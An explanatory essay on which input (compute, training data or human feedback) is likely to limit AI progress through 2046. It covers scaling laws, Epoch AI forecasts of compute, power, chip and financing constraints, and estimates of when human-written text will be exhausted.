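# Compute, data or human feedback: which input will limit AI progress over the next two decades

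## What compute, data and human feedback each do in training

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers find good values for these numbers through training, which uses computation (compute for short), data, and human judgement about which answers are good. It is an open question which of the three will run short first and so limit AI progress over the next two decades.

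In November 2022, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, forecast when training data would run out. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that training runs would use up high-quality text before 2026, lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. They suggested that data might then replace compute as the main limit on growth, but they hedged a good deal. Epoch staff, when polled, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040 at only about 20%. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date for text to between 2026 and 2032.

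### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. A developer gathers a huge body of text and splits it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla, in Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, compared this to a game in which the system guesses the next word of a cut-off text and is then corrected using the word that actually came next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. Each guess takes computation, because the software runs the model forwards to make the guess and then works backwards through it to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. Pretraining therefore uses enormous amounts of raw text and compute, but very little human judgement beyond deciding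 which web pages to discard. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens in this stage, according to Epoch AI's table of training runs.

A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering people, so developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on much less data. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, was trained on 366 billion tokens in pretraining and 13 billion in fine-tuning. At that size compute hardly matters, and the money goes to people who can write good answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Models already generate some of the examples,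 and the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B included more than 25 million of these synthetic examples.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no worked examples. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the scores are based on the judgement of people, who compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and stand in for the raters. This method relies mainly on human judgement. In other cases the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer for a maths problem, which researchers call a verifiable reward. People then build the tasks and checks instead of rating answers. Reinforcement learning can use a very large amount of compute, because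 the model makes a great many attempts and each may run to thousands of tokens. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) includes a guess that the reinforcement learning behind o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, took about as much compute as the whole pretraining of GPT-4.

### When an input is the binding constraint

All three inputs are always somewhat scarce, in that they cost money. An input is the binding constraint when more of it would speed up progress but more of the others would add little.

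Suppose a lab trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks with automatic tests until it passes every test on every attempt. All attempts now get the same score, so there is nothing left for training to reinforce. If the lab doubles its chips, the model finishes the same tasks in half the time but doesn't improve. Harder tasks would get it improving again, even on the old chips, so the lab is limited by its tasks rather than its compute.

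In May 2025, Redwood Research described AI companies as short of useful reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are tasks with tools and an automatic score, even though they probably had enough chips for around 30 times the RL compute of o3. Redwood was giving an outsider's impressions, which it warned were quite uncertain, and it expected the supply of environments to catch up with the chips pretty soon. Still, if the account is even roughly right, the input that limits progress can change within months. In the Hear This Idea interview, from the months after ChatGPT's release, Sevilla still said that data was not a bottleneck in the way that compute and algorithms had been, because developers did not yet have enough compute to use all the text they could get.

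### Short of what, exactly?

Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides data shortages into three kinds: quantity, quality and coverage. A lab short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as more Wikipedia or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. A lab short of quality has examples of the right skill, but their standard is too low. It needs better examples, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, or a better filter for junk. A lab short of coverage has no examples of the skill at all. One of Forethought's examples is building a financial model in Excel. A dataset may contain thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, so an AI model trained on it gets no examples of the steps involved.

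Forecasts that count tokens mostly measure quantity. Sevilla conceded this in his interview, saying that Epoch looked at dataset size "more by necessity than by choice" because quality is hard to measure. In the 2024 version of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues settled for a working definition in which one dataset is better than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires paying for a training run first.

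Data quality will also become harder to improve. Developers have so far improved it by drawing on what skilled people already know or have already built. Once models surpass those experts, humans or models will have to create better examples from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

Poor coverage is probably the most worrying shortage in a forecast to 2046, because more web text cannot fix it. Forethought finds it plausible that poor coverage could delay the automation of AI research itself. Code is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

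### The rule that ties compute to data

Quantity is at least something one can calculate. For a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens, training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) is about

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The factor of six is the sum of two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. A developer with a fixed $C$ must still choose between training a large model on less data and a smaller one on more.

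Until 2022, developers favored making models larger over training them on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the best-known models of the time, from GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, were trained on around 300 billion tokens.

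*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice and is the source of the 20-to-1 rule. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and used three methods to find the best split between model size and data. The easiest to picture fixes nine compute budgets and trains models of different sizes within each. For each budget, the final loss (the prediction error) plotted against model size forms a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models trained on too little data on the right. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget, and a line through the nine bottoms shows how the best size grows with compute. By this method, parameters should grow as $C^{0.49}$ and tokens as $C^{0.51}$. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. Model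 and dataset should therefore grow together, each roughly as the square root of compute. The team traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they had to be.

DeepMind then tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, one of its earlier models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. The team acknowledged that this was a single comparison at large scale, but the margin was wide.

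Now put 20 tokens per parameter into the compute formula. With $N = D/20$,

$$C \approx 6 \cdot \frac{D}{20} \cdot D = 0.3\,D^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \approx \sqrt{3.3\,C}.$$

A run of $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP then needs about 8 trillion tokens (some 6 trillion words) and a model of about 400 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, came close to that size, using $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP and 9 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. The shortcut's results are also close to Hoffmann and colleagues' projections for larger models.

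| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Projected tokens | Tokens from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.76\times10^{23}$ (Gopher's budget) | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| $9.90\times10^{24}$ | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 5.7 trillion |
| $3.43\times10^{25}$ | 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | 10.7 trillion |
| $1.27\times10^{26}$ | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 20.6 trillion |
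| $1.30\times10^{28}$ | 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 208 trillion |

Between the last two rows, compute rises about 100-fold and tokens about 10-fold, because tokens grow with the square root of compute. This is the main reason the supply of text has lasted this long. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. At that pace, compute rises 100-fold in just under three years, and the text needed to match it grows about 2.2 times a year. The stock of human text grows far more slowly than that.

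The rule covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, extra compute allows more attempts at tasks, and the data needed are tasks and scores. So 100 times more total compute calls for ten times more text only if developers keep splitting compute between the stages in the same proportions.

### What has changed since 2022

The square root has held up better than the 20. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used fits a formula for the loss,

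$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

in which $E$ is the error that no model could remove, the middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as it reads more. Their coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which clashed with their other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered 240 data points from the graphics file of a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got about 20. The original team confirmed the cause: they had averaged the errors across runs where they should have summed them, and the fitting software stopped too early as a result. This kind of slip matters a lot to anyone forecasting data demand. At $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP the faulty coefficients put the best dataset at about 16 trillion tokens, and the corrected ones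 at about 7.5 trillion.

The corrected formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a data shortage. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Doubling its parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.013. Doubling the text instead would use the same amount of compute and lower the loss by about 0.030. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would lower it by only 0.059. Constraints in pretraining tend to limit progress gradually, as in this example, and the lab with its 1,000 solved tasks is an extreme case.

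The best ratio of tokens to parameters, $D/N$, stays constant as compute grows if the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. This follows because, at the best split, a little extra compute helps equally whether it goes into parameters or tokens, so $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires $B$ to be about 2.85 times $A$. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has nearly equal exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as the square root of compute both on the Chinchilla data and on Farseer, a newer set of training runs.

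In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) at Meta dispute the constant ratio of tokens to parameters. They object that the formula adds its two terms, as if the value of a bigger model did not depend on how much data it is trained on. They link the terms with one more exponent, $k$, giving $L = (A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta})^k + E$, which cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. With this formula, the best ratio falls as compute grows when fitted to the Farseer runs, but rises when fitted to a set of their own runs. For $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, their Farseer fit gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the older formula, refitted to the same runs, gives several hundred. But the largest run in the main Farseer grid took about $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, so both estimates extrapolate by a factor of about 5,000, and the exact figure deserves little trust.

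The demand for text isn't very sensitive to the ratio of tokens to parameters. With compute $C$ and ratio $r$, the number of tokens needed is $D = \sqrt{rC/6}$, so doubling the ratio raises the demand by only 41%. On the exponents that Videau and colleagues report, 100 times more compute requires about 8 times more text on the Farseer runs and about 12 times more on their own, so 10 times remains a reasonable approximation. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was best for better data.

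Developers' choices change the ratio of tokens to parameters much more than any of these refits do. The 20-to-1 rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use has good reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that many open models are designed with both costs in mind, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes ratios far above 20 as deliberate. Meta trained both sizes of Llama 2 in Epoch AI's table on 2 trillion tokens, which is 29 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter model and 286 for the 7-billion one.

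Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, training data per active parameter has also grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, on any one token, and compute scales with that fraction. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, but 400 per active parameter.

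The rule is therefore a poor guide to how much text a particular company will use. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train, close to Nemotron's total. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on about 29 trillion tokens of text, more than three times Nemotron's 9 trillion and about three and a half times what the rule prescribes. Overtraining on that scale uses up the stock of text sooner, and Villalobos and colleagues allowed for an earlier date in their 2024 forecast for this reason.

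## How fast training compute can grow until 2046

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. The largest training run for which it has an estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took around $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the largest runs grew about fourfold a year between the two releases.

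According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, gives a rough idea of what is possible. It belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI puts its computing power at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days, with the chips running at 30 to 40% of their theoretical speed, the run would use 4 or 5 times $10^{27}$ FLOP, about ten times as much as Grok 4 and more than any reported run.

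### What the fivefold growth consists of

A developer can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation per dollar. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the cost of frontier runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, very close to the measured growth in compute. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023, and an older estimate in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had spending growing by a factor of only 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. The chip gains also come in jumps, with performance per dollar barely moving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

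Developers spend some of the extra money on longer training runs instead of more chips. In a sample of 38 frontier models, Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and it attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot get much longer, because a long run commits a developer to chips and methods that become outdated.

Suppose a lab must have a model ready by a fixed date. A run of $T$ years has to start $T$ years earlier, with the hardware and algorithms of that moment. If these improve at a continuous rate $g$, the value of the run is proportional to

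$$T\,e^{-gT},$$

which is greatest at $T = 1/g$. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is also Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range of 6 to 14 months. On current trends frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Fivefold growth would then drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers buy chips faster to make up for it.

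### The ceilings for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so six more years at that rate would bring them to $2\times10^{29}$, as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and delays within a single run. It gave every uncertain quantity a probability distribution and sampled from them all together. The estimate for data ranged from $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, which is too wide to rule out much.

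The power estimate starts from the cluster of 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a run of $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts including cooling and networking, so the cluster required 27 megawatts. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030. It also expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long, which would spread the work over more time. Together these changes divide the power by 24, leaving a demand of about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

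Epoch put the capacity of all American data centres at about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would take that to 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which ordinary uses such as web hosting would need 60. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the 30 gigawatts left for AI and devote 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run. After allowing for the uncertainties, Epoch estimated that 2 to 45 gigawatts could be available for such a run. A single campus seemed unlikely to exceed 5 gigawatts, so a larger run would have to draw power from sites in several regions. The data links between sites looked like a smaller problem, since faster switches and extra fibre cost little compared with the chips.

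The grid limits how quickly developers can add power. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch calculated that even if developers paid for all the power themselves, it would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. But a transmission line takes about ten years, and new plants in the United States have recently waited five years for a connection. Epoch therefore used the growth that utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

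A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one lab can secure at most a fifth of the supply, the world has to make about 100 million. In 2024 Nvidia was on course to ship up to 2 million H100s, which would use only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity at the relevant level of technology. Silicon was therefore plentiful, but there were shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and of packaging, the step that joins the two. Epoch projected that output would grow 30 to 100% a year, in line with expansion plans for memory and packaging. Its median projection of 100 million H100-equivalents for training would support a run of $9\times10^{29}$ FLOP.

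A less familiar limit is latency. Training goes through the data in batches, and the model must finish one batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. More chips can do more work in parallel within each step, but they cannot remove the delay between steps, which Epoch put at about 120 microseconds per layer at best. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model of 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Training it in nine months would leave a tenth of a second per batch, enough for 800 or 900 layers. Epoch found that this is about the largest model that could be trained in that time, and that training it would take $6\times10^{31}$ FLOP. Communication between servers adds delay, while larger batches would save time, and Epoch's final range for the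 limit was $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP.

| Constraint in 2030 | Supply available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ |
| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chip manufacture | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Latency | About nine months of sequential steps | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

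Epoch concluded that a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP was likely feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit and chips the next. This is a central estimate. At the low end of Epoch's range for power, the largest feasible run would be a tenth of that size. Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

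The estimated physical limits have held up well and, if anything, look too low, most clearly for chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study assumed that chip output would grow 30 to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which together give annual growth by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Actual growth is in the upper half of that range. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million around the middle of 2027.

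There are some signs that growth is slowing. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024. These hints are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Memory, one of the two shortages in the 2024 study, has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports growth of 4.1 times a year in AI chips' total memory bandwidth, the speed at which they can read and write data. Demand has also kept up, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

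Power supply has also grown faster than the utilities' forecasts implied. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That would exceed the 8 gigawatts that Epoch thought the best-supplied developer could put into one training run in 2030. OpenAI has an incentive to make ambitious forecasts, and its figure covers all its work rather than a single run. But gigawatt-scale data centres now take only about two years to build, so the 2027 forecast may be achievable.

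Growth may be harder to sustain at single sites. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its data show Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At the same pace, the largest site would have about 6.5 million by January 2028, but the largest one Epoch lists for that month, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million. Unknown projects may close the gap, and developers can train across several sites anyway.

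The greatest doubt in the 2024 study was whether enough money would be available, and so far it clearly has been. Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of \$1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Finance now looks more likely than power or chips to be the first constraint to slow the growth of compute.

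### How companies divide their chips

A company can also enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips away from other work. In principle, it could move a lot of them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

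Denain and Wu then checked two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they went public. They estimated the share for final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai by converting the FLOP of each published model into dollars, using plausible ranges for chip prices and for how busy the chips were. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between \$5 million and \$51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and business, and final runs are estimated to be the smaller part of the spending at all three.

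This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's 2024 study, which assumed that a leading company could put 80% of its chips into one run. Using 80% of the chips for six months would take about 40% of a year's compute, which is still over four times the share that OpenAI's final runs used in 2024. Unless companies devote a much larger share of their chips to one run than they have so far, the largest run will be well below what the hardware allows.

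Experiments are hard to cut because labs use them to find better algorithms. A lab that raised the share of its research compute used for final training runs from a tenth to half could make those runs five times larger. That equals about one year of growth at the recent pace, and the lab could do it only once.

Inference, or running finished models for users, takes an even larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and R&D in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024. Growing demand is pushing inference's share up further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has grown about tenfold. The comparison is loose, because outsiders don't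 know how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. Still, Anthropic has already cut users' quotas at peak hours.

Better hardware and software relieve some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. But the labs' own researchers also use agents heavily, and the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month.

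Reinforcement learning takes chips that could be used for pretraining, and it uses them less efficiently. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, so the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and clearly less in reinforcement learning. A dollar moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore buys fewer FLOP, although those FLOP may well be worth more. As a result, growth in training FLOP can slow even while a lab's total effort keeps growing.

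### Why growth should slow after about 2029

Most forecasts end in 2030. Growth in training compute after that depends mainly on how long budgets can keep rising, and a simple calculation suggests they will not rise for long past 2030.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. By 2024, a leading training system had about 100,000 H100s and cost \$4 to \$5 billion, including buildings and networks. The site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI should reach a million H100-equivalents in late 2026, at a cost of about \$25 billion. At this pace, leading training systems get about 3.5 times more powerful and 2.35 times more expensive each year. If the trend continued, a leading system would cost about \$140 billion in 2028 and \$770 billion in 2030. A company with the revenue of today's technology giants might just be able to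 pay for the 2028 system, but a company could afford the 2030 system only if AI had become a far bigger business than those giants are today.

Suppose budgets level off at \$140 billion. Training systems would by then be about 2,000 times more powerful than in 2022, enough for a run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP. From there compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would take

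$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22.6 \text{ years},$$

so it would arrive around 2050. The gain of six years would stretch over more than twenty.

Assuming completely flat budgets is too pessimistic, however. During the dot-com boom, around 2000, the largest telecoms projects cost \$19 to \$26 billion in today's money, and many of the companies behind them collapsed. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could each invest about \$80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI followed the same course, with a bust in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower base, budgets would grow roughly 10% a year on average. Compute would then grow about 1.55 times a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. A supply-side estimate gives almost the same rate, with chip output growing 1.3 times a year and chip performance 1.2 times. Nvidia's profit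 margins could also shrink, but even eliminating them would save less than three years, as a one-time gain.

The least certain number in all these estimates is the 1.4 for chip improvement. Chips get better partly because the industry spends more and more on research, and much of that money now comes from AI. If AI spending stalls, chip progress may slow too. But progress might also continue, since phones and other products help fund chip research, and the trend has continued despite many predictions that it would end.

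| Yearly growth after 2028 | Assumption | Run in 2046 (FLOP) | Second 2,000-fold increase complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Flat budgets, chips improve at about half the usual pace | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | About 2070 |
| 1.4 times | Flat budgets, chips improve at the usual pace | $2\times10^{31}$ | About 2050 |
| 1.49 times | Flat budgets, chips improve as they have since 2023 | $7\times10^{31}$ | About 2047 |
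| 1.55 times | Budgets grow 10% a year | $1.3\times10^{32}$ | About 2045 |

All four rows start from $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028. If budgets level off that year, the $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP that Epoch thought feasible by 2030 would arrive in 2032, about two years late. Latency was a remote concern for 2030, but the last three rows end within or just above the 2024 study's range for the latency limit. By the 2040s, developers may need faster networks or larger batches to use the compute they can afford.

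The year the plateau starts matters a great deal, because one more year of growth at 3.5 times increases compute as much as almost four years at 1.4 times. A plateau in 2030 instead of 2028 would change the whole table. Revenue in 2026 suggests the plateau could come later. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from \$9 billion to \$30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly near \$45 billion by May.

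The leading labs' share of the world's compute points to a similar date. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

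### Longer waits between investments

Even if the money exists, investors will probably pay for one tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Epoch AI argues that each round will take longer than the last, because larger projects need infrastructure that takes longer to build. A company can rent up to about \$30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and a new data centre costing \$3 billion takes one to two years. At \$10 to \$30 billion, a company may need its own power plant, which adds up to two or three years. Investment of around \$300 billion would require new chip factories, which would take four to five years.

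Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use. In mid-2025 OpenAI was using more than \$15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The size of the effect is a guess. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds eight months to the wait, but says it could be four. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects normally take one or two years. Epoch also expected Meta's Hyperion to arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer data, perhaps for an earlier phase of the project, put Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

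Growth in the companies' spending has not slowed so far either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, with Anthropic spending nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But much of this growth came from renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Anthropic, for instance, took over all of Colossus 1 from xAI. Companies can avoid waiting for new factories this way only while there are other users to outbid. The prediction about lead times can be properly tested once there are none left, towards the end of the decade.

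### What would keep growth fast

To keep compute growing 4 times a year while computing power per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year. Spending of \$1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach \$19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. No ordinary software business could pay for this. But employers worldwide pay about \$60 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and if AI could do a large part of all human work, a company that captured even a modest share of that money could justify spending trillions on new data centres. Automation could also shorten the lead times if robots sped up construction or AI systems designed the projects.

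So the slowdown depends on how much AI is worth by about 2029. If it is very useful but no more than that, compute would grow by a factor of around 1.4 to 1.55 a year for most of the period to 2046. If it replaces labour on a large scale, growth could stay near its recent pace for some years longer, until power, factories or latency limited it. Governments could also bring spending forward, without waiting for revenue, through something like a Manhattan Project.

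Slower compute growth would delay any shortage of text. If compute grows 1.4 times a year, demand for text rises by only about 18% a year under the square-root rule, instead of more than doubling.

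## How much human text there is, and when training will have used it

The date of a text shortage depends on demand, which follows compute, and on how much human-written text web crawlers can reach. Nobody has counted that text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated it in 2022 and again in 2024. Both times, they projected the stock of text and the size of training sets, then looked for the year when the two would be equal. Most of their inputs were rough, so they gave each one a range and got a spread of dates.

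### The 2022 forecast

In 2022 they split text into two stocks. High-quality text was roughly an even mix of selected web pages and curated collections such as books and papers. They estimated its size by starting with the collections. Up to 170 million scientific papers of 6,000 words each come to about a trillion words. Digitised books added 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words and public code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Books, papers and code made up 30 to 50% of the high-quality text in the training sets of the time, so they scaled up the sum to get a total of about 10 trillion tokens, growing by about 4% a year.

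Their estimates for low-quality text, meaning ordinary writing online, were much less precise. One model multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words each per year. Another multiplied the tens of billions of pages that search engines list by an assumed 500 to 50,000 words each, which gives 10 to 1,000 trillion words.

They also projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other started from a forecast of training compute and calculated the best dataset size for each year's budget, which grew with the square root of compute. Each cell below gives the median year in which demand reaches the stock, with the 90% interval in brackets.

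| Stock | Demand from past dataset growth | Demand from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

The two projections agree on when training will have used up high-quality text because training sets were already close to that point, and the growth rate hardly matters over a year or two. Their dates for low-quality text are eight years apart because datasets had been growing faster than the square root of projected compute, and that difference adds up over a decade or more.

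### Why the dates alone don't show that compute binds first

The claim that compute limits AI until the mid-2020s or the 2030s, and data after that, is an inference from this table. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that data would become the main bottleneck once the stock ran out. If so, developers can get all the text their chips can process until then, so compute must be the limit. The change comes in the mid-2020s if only high-quality text is usable for training, or in the 2030s if models can also learn from lower-quality text.

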